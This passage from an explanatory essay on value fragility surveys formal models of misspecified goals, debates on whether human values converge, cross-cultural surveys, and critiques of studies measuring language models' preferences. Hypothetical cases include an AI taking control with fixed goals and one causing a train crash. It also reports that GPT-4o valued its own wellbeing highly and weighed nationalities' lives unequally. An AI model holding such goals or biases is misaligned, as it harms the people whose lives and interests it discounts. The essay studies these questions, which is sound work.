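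Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about what happens to things people value when a goal omits them. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together. She gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them, which it pursues indefinitely. If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute she left out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to increase something its goal includes.

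That needn't be terrible. In the $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ case, $b$ falls to its minimum but most of the value survives. The theorem guarantees a loss of any size only under two more conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. Second, at least one of the forgotten attributes must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the guarantee applies whichever attributes she mentioned.

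The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal. Total value rises for a while, levels off, and eventually falls below where it started.

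### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

Grace objects that the usual examples of fragility remove a value completely, although the worry was supposed to be about getting values slightly wrong. Forgetting to tell an AI that consciousness is good is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. Software that has learned from pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but its model of a face normally includes nostrils. An AI that had learned what people value might similarly get everything slightly wrong but leave nothing out. The future it ranked highest could then be wonderful, even if we could imagine a better one with enough thought.

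The budget model partly supports her. Suppose the optimiser cares about both goods and maximises $a^w b^{1-w}$, so it spends a share $w$ of the budget on $a$. Humans weight the two goods equally.

| What the optimiser maximises | Share spent on $a$ | Value kept if human value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ | Value kept if human value is $\sqrt{ab}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| $a^{0.9}b^{0.1}$ | 90% | 89% | 60% |
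| $a^{0.6}b^{0.4}$ | 60% | over 99% | 98% |
| $0.51a+0.49b$ | 100% | 71% | 0% |

Giving $a$ a weight of 0.6 where it should have had 0.5 loses almost no value, and even a weight of 0.9 preserves quite a lot. The last row fits Grace's argument less well. The optimiser there has the right list of goods and almost the right weights, but it is wrong about how the goods combine. A unit of $a$ is always worth slightly more to it than a unit of $b$, however little $b$ there is, so it spends the whole budget on $a$.

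Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study optimisers of this sort, which care about everything people care about but trade the goods off differently. They describe a restaurant AI that, like its owners, wants to serve more meals and have more satisfied customers, but could still decide to serve as many terrible meals as possible. They prove that for any outcome where the only way to get more of one good is to accept less of another, there is a way of valuing all the goods that makes that outcome the best one.

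They also show that a small disagreement can lead to catastrophe if it comes in the wrong place. In another example, an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach. It agrees exactly with people about how good three of the four settings are, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. If it optimises fully, it will cause the crash. With more switches there are many more settings, but one mistaken score could still cause a crash. They prove that when outcomes vary continuously, a catastrophic goal always exists, however closely we require it to match human values over the rest of the range.

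But these proofs show that bad goals exist, not how likely training is to produce one. It would be strange for an AI to learn a goal that agreed with ours nearly everywhere but ranked the worst possible outcome highest. Cross and colleagues expect that if an AI had to agree closely with people, the most natural goals for it to learn would lead to good outcomes.

Turner replies to Grace that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. He treats fragility as how much worse the outcome gets when the motives of whoever is in control are changed, given how the rest of the world works. The answer depends on the kind of change, such as whether a good's weight moves from 0.5 to 0.6 or the good is removed altogether. It also depends on the rest of the world. Two people who agree about human values may therefore disagree about whether value is fragile, with one saying it is because they imagine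 an AI taking over at once with its goals fixed for ever, and the other saying it isn't because they imagine many AIs that people keep correcting.

Even "slightly wrong" is hard to define, because two ideas that an AI treats as nearly the same may be very different to us. The faces example has this problem. If researchers search for the picture that most strongly excites part of an image-recognition network, without constraints to keep it natural, they tend to get noise and odd patterns instead of a perfect example of what that part detects. Software that draws typical faces does well because it stays close to the faces it learned from. An AI looking for the highest-scoring possible future would be doing something more like the search, and it could easily choose a future unlike any on which its ideas about value had been tested. This seems to me the best answer to Grace, although it assumes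 that the AI searches that hard and that nobody improves its ideas along the way.

Grace also points out that people would have time to correct an AI that gained influence gradually, so what matters is whether the corrections keep pace. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives her some support. In one version, the person gives the robot a new goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes she currently cares most about. If the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly, she gains at every step until those attributes no longer matter more to her than the rest. If it can also keep constant everything its goal leaves out, a suitable series of goals will lead to her best outcome. Both results depend on the robot letting her change its goal, and keeping everything else constant would be very hard in practice.

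### Satiable wants, divided power and restraint

The optimisers in these models always want more of what they value. Suppose instead that one wants $a$ only up to 0.3 of the budget, and after that has a faint preference for $b$. It will spend the other 0.7 on $b$, which preserves 92 per cent of the best result even if human value is $\sqrt{ab}$. Without the faint preference, it would have no reason to spend the rest on $b$, and might spend it on checking its work, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips. Carlsmith adds that if an AI has many wants, the one that takes the most resources to satisfy is likely to end up with most of them, so a single insatiable want could undo the benefit of the others being limited.

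Human wants may be satiable too. If people would be content with 1 per cent of all resources, an AI could satisfy them by giving up very little. It would still need a reason to do so, and an AI that wanted only $a$ would have none. Cross and colleagues find a more direct benefit in their model with a finite number of outcomes. The more outcomes people regard as perfect, the more mistakes a goal must contain to be catastrophic, because it has to be wrong about every perfect outcome as well as a terrible one.

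Dividing power helps a great deal if people keep some of it. Suppose the optimiser controls 90 per cent of the budget and spends it on $a$, while people control 10 per cent and spend it on $b$. If human value is $\sqrt{ab}$, people get 60 per cent of the best possible result, even though the optimiser doesn't care about $b$. The first small amount of $b$ is extremely valuable for the same reason that having none is disastrous.

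It is less clear what happens if people have no share. Carlsmith notes that many people expect a world run by many different AIs to go better than a world run by one, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this. One AI might fill its territory with paperclips and another might fill its own with staples, and we would be no better off than if a single AI ran everything.

The budget model suggests one way that having AIs with different values could help. If one AI wants only $a$, another wants only $b$, and they are equally powerful, they will spend half the budget on $a$ and half on $b$. That is the best possible outcome for people, though neither AI cares about them. For this to work, at least one AI must want each thing we need, and the things must be valuable even when they are in separate places. If one region were full of novelty that nobody experienced, and the next held conscious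 beings who repeated one moment for ever, nobody would have a varied life.

An optimiser could also optimise less strongly. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the very best. In the heavy-tailed model, A's favourite outcome was worth about 0.1 to B. If A picks at random from its top 1 per cent, B can expect about 2.1, because most of the outcomes in that group rank highly due to a high $V$ and only a few due to an extreme error.

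When the errors are harmless, restraint makes the expected outcome worse. In the bell-curve model, the same rule would reduce B's expected score from 4.38 to 2.4. To decide how hard an AI should optimise, we would want to know how heavy the tail of its errors is, which is difficult to measure because the errors that matter most are the rarest.

Restraint also does little good when two sets of values are far apart. Even a paperclip maker that doesn't optimise hard produces very little that people want. Restraint helps more when an AI is trying to be helpful and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what those words mean. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how hard such an AI would have to optimise before it behaved very differently from one that understood them properly.

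## How similar are the values of different people?

The case for value fragility applies to people as well as machines, so if it is right, people with enough power should be a danger to one another. If they aren't, something must make the differences between their values fairly harmless, and that might also apply to some AI systems. Human values are also much easier to study than those of future AIs, because psychologists and anthropologists have been comparing them for decades.

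### From distrusting AI to distrusting everyone

Carlsmith takes this reasoning to its conclusion in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. By "atheism" he means a refusal to trust powers outside oneself to produce a good future. Yudkowsky distrusts AIs in this way but trusts people to some extent, and Carlsmith asks what justifies the exception.

Carlsmith starts with Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures, such as endless repetition or a life of simulated experiences. Some of Carlsmith's friends think these futures would be fine, though he admits that his friends are unusual. If they would still think so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards their values are little better than a paperclip maximiser's.

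Carlsmith thinks people might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. People share bodies, genes, a type of brain and much of their upbringing, but it doesn't follow that they are similar enough to agree. The usual reasons for expecting an AI's values to go astray on reflection also seem to apply to people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of competing drives, with final goals that depend on exactly how each mind sorts out the tangle. Human minds are tangled too. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects values, whether the mind is human or artificial.

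Carlsmith then considers classical utilitarians, who agree with each other about nearly everything. They want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. With unlimited power, they might fill the universe with "hedonium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. But they would need to decide which experience was the most pleasant. Two groups might choose different kinds of hedonium, and if value is fragile, each would see the other's universe as a waste.

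How bad this would be depends on how much each group values the other's hedonium. If the first group thinks hedonium-2 is 95 per cent as good as hedonium-1, it would lose only 5 per cent of the value when the other group took over. It would lose everything only if it thought hedonium-2 was worthless, which would be an odd view for people who care about pleasure and accept that hedonium-2 is pleasant. A more convincing example is the difference between classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of the two groups often read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but the classical utilitarians' ideal future is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' may be completely empty.

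Selfishness causes a simpler problem. If Bob wants pleasure and status for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally, their values have the same form but they can't both have the whole universe. Most people are not complete egoists, but they favour themselves, their families and their communities.

If any difference in values is enough to make someone untrustworthy, I can't trust anyone else to control the future, because everyone's values differ at least slightly from mine. I can't trust my future self either, because my values might change if I read a book or fall in love. I would therefore have to become dictator immediately.

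Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that most of the argument's assumptions are open to question. He also doubts that we should judge one another by what each of us would do as a superintelligent dictator. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep any one person from ruling everyone else. He therefore suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. That isn't very reassuring, because AI could upset the balance, and people with good values would still need enough power to protect themselves.

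One reader of the essay objected that similar reasoning would imply that population growth is bad for us. Each new person has different values from ours and reduces our share of power, but the reader doubted that we would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that it is bad to share a world with agents whose values differ from ours. It applies less well to dictators, because a newborn has no power and grows up needing other people's work and goodwill.

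### Moral systems on familiar and unfamiliar ground

People with quite different moral theories agree on many everyday questions. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) explains how this could happen even if their ideal futures had almost nothing in common.

He starts with how a child might learn the word "happy". Her parents tell her that a rich man with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in constant pain is not. She can't learn from these examples whether happiness means being satisfied with your life or feeling a lot of positive emotion, because the rich man has both and the prisoner has neither. The difference matters when researchers compare countries. If they ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come top, but if they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries do. Two people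 could agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice that they meant slightly different things by the word.

Alexander thinks we learn morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. With unlimited power, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers might spend eternity singing hymns in enormous jewelled cubes. He compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, several of which share a stretch of track. Passengers travelling along that stretch can take any train, but the lines then separate and end on opposite sides of the map.

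Alexander's train map illustrates a worse problem than the statistical pattern in his title. People with the strongest arms don't usually have the strongest grip, but their grip is still pretty strong. If morality were like that, the utilitarian's ideal universe would be a good second choice for the believer, but Alexander thinks the believer would find it abominable. In terms of the earlier models, the two sets of values are no longer linked, as happened with smiles and happiness.

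He finds the same conflict in his own moral intuitions. He feels he should follow all the lines at once, so any future that follows just one of them seems repugnant to him. He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on what we mean by it. Anyone who thinks there are moral facts can try to do what is right. For everyone else, one reader suggested the cautious approach of scoring each plan by every moral system and choosing the plan whose lowest score is highest. That would rule out the rats and the cubes, but we would first have to agree on which systems to include and how to put them on a common scale.

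Grace and her colleagues apply the same idea to AI in *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, published by the research group AI Impacts. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. AI could give some people this much power, so even an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could cause what most people would consider a catastrophe.

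AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people might substantially agree after a great deal of reflection. If so, the outcome would depend on whether the people in power reflected before they acted, because they could do a lot of damage before reflection changed their minds.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys and ethnographies find a good deal of agreement between groups of people. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how highly people in different countries rated ten broad values. It used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, as well as samples of schoolteachers from 56 countries and students from 54. The most important values were consistently benevolence, self-direction and universalism (roughly, concern for all people and for nature). Power, tradition and stimulation came last. In 83 per cent of the samples, the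 order of importance correlated at 0.80 or higher with the order across all cultures.

That is impressive agreement, but it leaves room for differences that could matter a great deal to an optimiser. Swapping the first and fifth values in a list of ten, for example, produces a ranking that still has a correlation of about 0.81 with the original. An agent that put pleasure where most people put kindness could therefore have a ranking that correlates highly with theirs.

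Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, looked at whole groups instead of averages. They used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They compared groups by gender, age, education, income, religion and country on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values, trust in other people and opinions on which acts are justifiable. For each pair of groups, they treated the answers as two bell curves and worked out how much of their area overlapped. If the curves have the same spread and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the overlap is

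$$2\,\Phi(-d/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. When $d$ is 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference, the overlap is 80 per cent.

The average overlap across comparisons was 93 per cent. It was 97 per cent between men and women, 96 per cent between income groups and 84 per cent between countries. Some countries differed far more on particular questions. The lowest overlap was 6 per cent, on whether things like abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median score was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands and Sweden.

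A large overlap between groups means that knowing which group someone belongs to tells us little about her answers, but individuals can still disagree. If half the people in each of two countries think abortion is always justifiable and the other half think it never is, the two countries overlap completely, yet everyone disagrees with half the people in her own country. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, note that earlier research found clearly more variation in values within countries than between them. In their own work with students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, they found several meaningful differences in the behaviour that students gave as examples of the same value, so two people who both rate equality highly may want different things.

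In World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, national averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions, especially those about tolerance and obedience. The share of Australians who chose obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 per cent when the survey first asked to 18 per cent in the most recent data, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent. The divergence has slowed, though, and countries in the same region have become more similar.

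The strongest evidence for shared morals comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), which tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, then recorded whether each paragraph presented any of these behaviours as morally good or bad. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who admired open theft as a display of dominance, though seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

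The raters sometimes disagreed at first about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, especially about fairness, but they never disagreed about whether a judgement was positive or negative. The typical society had evidence for only four or five of the seven behaviours, so the evidence is patchier than the total suggests. The choice of behaviours may also have contributed to the agreement between societies. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory behind the study neglects disgust and purity. These are closely related to the sexual and personal questions on which Hanel, Maio and Manstead found the widest gaps between countries.

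People can also share all seven values and still be enemies, as two feuding clans might. Curry and colleagues counted going to war to defend one's group as helping the group, and avenging a dead relative as helping family. They also found 18 cases in which the values conflicted, half of them between helping family and helping the wider group. Their study shows that people generally approve of the same kinds of behaviour, but not that they would make the same choice when they had to choose between values, or that they would want the same people to benefit.

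All of these studies measure what people say they value, or what their societies praise, in circumstances they know. This is closest to the loosest sense of similarity, in which agents agree about everyday choices. None of the studies measures what people would value on reflection or what they would do with a galaxy. They are good evidence that human values are not scattered at random, but they don't show that one person would be happy with another's ideal future.

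### Would reflection bring people together?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill from the research organisation Forethought, asks whether most people with power would eventually work out what is good and want to bring it about. They doubt it, and they think present agreement is weak evidence for it. People with different goals agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would both build hospitals, but once everyone was healthy, the first might want to put people into a state of undifferentiated bliss in which they had hardly any preferences left.

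People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation and the church prohibited polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values could move much further apart if they did more, just as two walkers who start from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

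If moral realism is true, there is a moral truth that people's values could converge on. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that it would seem strange or even alien to most people. People could learn the truth and ignore it if moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate anyone. If such beliefs do motivate people, those who suspect that the truth would require them to give up a lot have a reason to avoid learning it.

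If there are no moral facts, people's values may be closer to what they already want, but there is less reason to expect different people's values to converge. What is good for a person to promote might be whatever an ideal version of them would want. But there are many ways to idealise a person, depending on which intuitions they trust, how much they care about consistency, and how far they are willing to move from where they started. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would agree on what to promote only if they picked the same best experience from a vast range, most of which nobody has ever had. This supports Carlsmith's worry about hedonium-1 and hedonium-2.

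On this basis, Moorhouse and MacAskill question the view, common in debates about AI, that humans would converge with one another on reflection but AIs and aliens wouldn't. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If people did all reach it, the likely reason would be something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments for the right moral view, which might lead AIs and aliens there too. Their argument depends on the target being narrow. If a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one, people would only need to agree roughly, and shared human preferences might be enough.

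Selfish wants don't have to run out as people get richer, since someone could want to collect galaxies. So wealth may not solve the problem, though some people hope that once everyone has all the food, houses and holidays they want, they might spend the rest of their money on others. Billionaires have about $16 trillion in total, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of that income.

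### Trading between different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only some people end up with good values and trade with everyone else. Trade can work very well when people want different resources. Suppose Nora mainly wants to preserve living landscapes close to home, and Tom wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. Nora gives 90 points to controlling our galaxy and 10 to controlling all the others. Tom gives 1 point to ours and 99 to the others, because they contain nearly all the space. Someone who controls only part of either gets the same fraction of its points.

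| Starting position | Nora before trade | Tom before trade | Nora after trade | Tom after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls half of everything | 50 | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Nora controls 10%, Tom 90% | 10 | 90 | 90 | 99 |

In both cases, Nora gives Tom her share of the distant galaxies in return for his share of ours. Even when she starts with only a tenth of everything, she ends up with nine tenths of what she wants, and Tom gains as well. (Tom could bargain for a better price, but Nora would still have a lot to gain.)

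Trade doesn't work for two utilitarians who want hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, if each thinks the other's kind is worthless. They both want as many galaxies as possible and don't care which ones. If each has half, each scores 50, and one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. Similar values can therefore make trade harder. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie would probably find it easier to make a deal with Claudia than with Bob.

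The utilitarians could do better with a compromise that suited them both. If each thought a certain experience was 80 per cent as good as their favourite, they could devote everything to it and both score 80 out of 100. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good, and suggest that people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create beings who have both. They think such compromises are unlikely between groups that always want more resources and have very particular ideas about how to use them. There may be more of these groups in future, because very rich people will already have satisfied their limited wants.

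Threats could also undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. Advanced AI might make trade easier by allowing people to sign contracts that nobody could break, but Alice could use the same technology to commit herself to her threat.

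Even a few threats could matter a lot if someone carried them out. Suppose that after Tom's trade, someone uses 1 per cent of the distant galaxies to create suffering. If Tom thinks this suffering is 50 times as bad as the same amount of joy would be good, he loses about 50 points, roughly what he gained by trading from an equal start. People with good values may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely and aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

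MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he gives a best guess of 5 to 10 per cent, largely because of the chance that some people will converge on good values and trade with the rest. The guess leaves out the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering. Trade can also only help people who are allowed to use what they get and have something to offer. A majority could ban whatever a minority valued most. If Tom controlled everything from the start, Nora would have nothing to offer him for our galaxy, so he would have no reason to let her have it, even though it is worth only one point to him.

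## How close are the measured values of today's AI systems to ours and to each other's?

Psychologists find out what people value mostly by asking them, and researchers have begun doing the same with AI systems. The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. They gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, thousands of choices between two outcomes, then checked whether the answers fitted a utility function. They concluded that larger models have more coherent values, and that these values become more alike as models get more capable. They also reported that one model valued some nationalities' lives far more than others'. This finding got most of the attention and criticism.

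### Choosing between a kayak and an asteroid

The main experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were small and personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, while others were global, such as a 10 per cent fall in poverty or a devastating asteroid strike. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked the model which it would prefer, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B".

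There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about roughly 9,000, concentrating on those where the answer was hardest to predict. They put each question to the model 20 times, ten in each order. Then they fitted a model in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

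$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the AI should choose the horse about 84 per cent of the time.

To test for coherence, the researchers used the fitted utilities to predict choices between pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the predictions were right 92 per cent of the time. For a program that answered at random, they were right 50 per cent of the time. Circular preferences, like those of Grace's agent with the fruit, turned up in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples they checked in the largest models. Across models, the accuracy of the predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. (The paper often speaks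 of "scale", but its charts mostly use exam scores.)

More capable models also came closer to valuing gambles as an expected-utility maximiser would. In the largest Llama model tested this way, researchers could use a simple statistical tool to estimate the utilities from the network's internal activity nearly as well as they could from its choices. So the answers are probably not improvised for each question.

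*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that this coherence may be unsurprising, since developers train and fine-tune models according to the axioms of rational choice. Training a chatbot to score well on a reward model, for example, assumes that each answer has a score. This may explain some of the coherence, but not why models rank the outcomes as they do. Coherence also isn't evidence of good values, since a paperclip maximiser would easily pass a test for it.

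### Do the models agree because they share values?

Mazeika and colleagues say they tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, but an appendix lists 33 models used in most of the experiments. Their chart of the similarity between models' utilities includes 21 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba, but not Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. The six highest-scoring models in the chart come from only three companies.

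Models with higher exam scores are clearly more similar to each other. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in exam score and measured how much the utilities varied within each group. This variation had a correlation of −0.98 with exam scores. The trend is strong, but the correlation overstates how consistent it is, because neighbouring groups share most of their members.

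Some of it could appear even if no model's values differed from any other's. Weak models answer erratically, so their fitted utilities contain a lot of noise, and noise makes two sets of scores look less alike. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. Two models with identical values and reliabilities of 0.3 would have a measured correlation of only 0.3. If their reliabilities rose to 0.95, so would the correlation. Since the weaker models were also the ones whose choices were hardest to predict, this probably accounts for part of the convergence.

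The list of outcomes also makes agreement easy. Almost anyone would prefer receiving half a million dollars to an asteroid strike, and enough comparisons like that will produce a high correlation even between agents who disagree on every difficult one.

The researchers favour shared training data as the explanation. Developers use much of the same text, so their models may pick up similar evaluations along with similar facts. The researchers didn't test this, which would require models trained on very different text. They also can't separate the effect of the text from that of post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, because every model on the list had been through some version of that stage. If several companies hire people to reward polite, cautious answers, their assistants will tend to give similar answers whatever they first learned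 from the web.

Another experiment in the paper shows that later training can change a model's preferences substantially. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly, with a large Llama model playing six Americans for each question, and trained a smaller Llama model on about 10,000 of the assembly's votes. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. A developer could presumably train an assistant to have unusual preferences in much the same way, so the convergence may last only as long as companies want similar assistants.

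These results don't show how close the models are to people, because the assembly was simulated. A further test compared models' views on 150 American policies with those of politicians, but the politicians' positions were a Llama model's guesses. Most models clustered tightly together in that test. Comparing the models with one another is also difficult, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model's score for an outcome depends on what it already believes. A model that thinks cancer has been cured may give a low score to the news that it has, even if it cares about cancer as much as any other model.

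### Trading lives

The most quoted finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked it to make that trade. The researchers asked it to compare various numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of people saved. If two countries have the same $a$, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is

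$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a}.$$

This can turn a small preference into a large ratio. Suppose the two $b$s differ by 0.5. If $a$ is 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.6 American lives to the AI. If $a$ is 0.2, because the AI's choices depend little on how many people are saved, one Japanese life is worth about 12 American lives. So a large exchange rate may come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak response to the number of people saved.

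One early critic said that describing GPT-4o as "willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" suggests behaviour that nobody had tested. GPT-4o might recommend a military plan that sacrificed nine Americans to save one Japanese person, count Japanese lives ten times as much as American lives when comparing charities, or accept ten times the risk of death for American staff if it ran a company. Researchers could test each of these in a simulation by changing the nationalities and seeing whether the decision changed. The critic thought GPT-4o's forced choices were very little evidence about any of them. A person told to answer "A" or "B" might think the question absurd and pick one anyway.

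Mazeika replied that economists often use forced choices, and that the fitted model treats an agent who picks at random as indifferent. He also argued that stated values matter even when conduct doesn't match them, because most people would worry about someone who said he hated people from a certain country, whether or not he would ever hurt one. That is a fair reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that a ratio of ten to one would hold in any actual decision.

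A second critic reran the experiment with the released code and found that the ratios depended heavily on the wording. The original question doesn't specify what happens to the people in the option the AI rejects, so it could mean "which group would you save?" or "which piece of news would you rather hear?". The critic reworded it to state that if one group was saved, the other would die.

| GPT-4o's implied exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that says who dies |
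|---|---|---|
| American lives worth one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives worth one Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christian lives worth one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The preference became much weaker, but the order of the three countries stayed the same, with Nigeria first and the United States last. Mazeika answered that the questions were meant to be about news, and that making the options exclusive describes different states of the world, so different utilities were to be expected. The critic pointed out that the utilities then don't measure what a life is worth. If you hear that somebody has recovered from a terminal illness, for example, you may also learn something about her country's hospitals.

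Mazeika agreed that the models don't have one utility function that applies in every setting, and said that the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before they answered. That makes the result much less worrying, because an AI system trusted with decisions about people's lives would probably have time to reason. The uneven rates in the models' snap answers might still affect quick, routine judgements.

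The paper also reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The second critic doubted this after a smaller test on a related model, GPT-4o mini. That model valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant)", and least for "an AI assistant". Perhaps it didn't take "you" to mean an AI. If so, the apparent selfishness could partly be the ordinary human preference for oneself, copied from human writing.

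In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium later used a similar method to calculate new exchange rates, and puts GPT-4o's original ratio of American to Nigerian lives at roughly 20 to 1. Repeating the method can show whether the pattern recurs, but not whether the models understand the question as a choice about who lives.

### Order and indifference

Mazeika and colleagues found that when a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. For example, GPT-4o always picked whichever option came first when offered a car or $3,000, but it chose the same outcome in either order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other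 choices better. This is good evidence for their interpretation, but a model's answer to any one question may still reflect only the order of the options.

Letting models say that they have no preference would be more direct. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show that rating scales with a neutral option can give very different results from scales without one. They warn that somebody could design a survey to make a model appear to have almost any cultural preference, and think this should affect how people interpret GPT-4o's exchange rates.

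### The same question in a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's utilities changed with how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities hardly changed. But none of these changes gave the model a reason to answer differently, since even the added code was unrelated to the choice.

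Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. They asked about every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each setting, and let the models write a few hundred words of reasoning before answering.

The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two settings. Averting nuclear war still matters more than receiving a dollar when the question comes up in a school essay. The relative sizes of the utilities were much less stable. To measure this, the researchers calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes in every setting, then divided each pair's largest rate by its smallest.

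| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two settings | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest, for the median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.5 |
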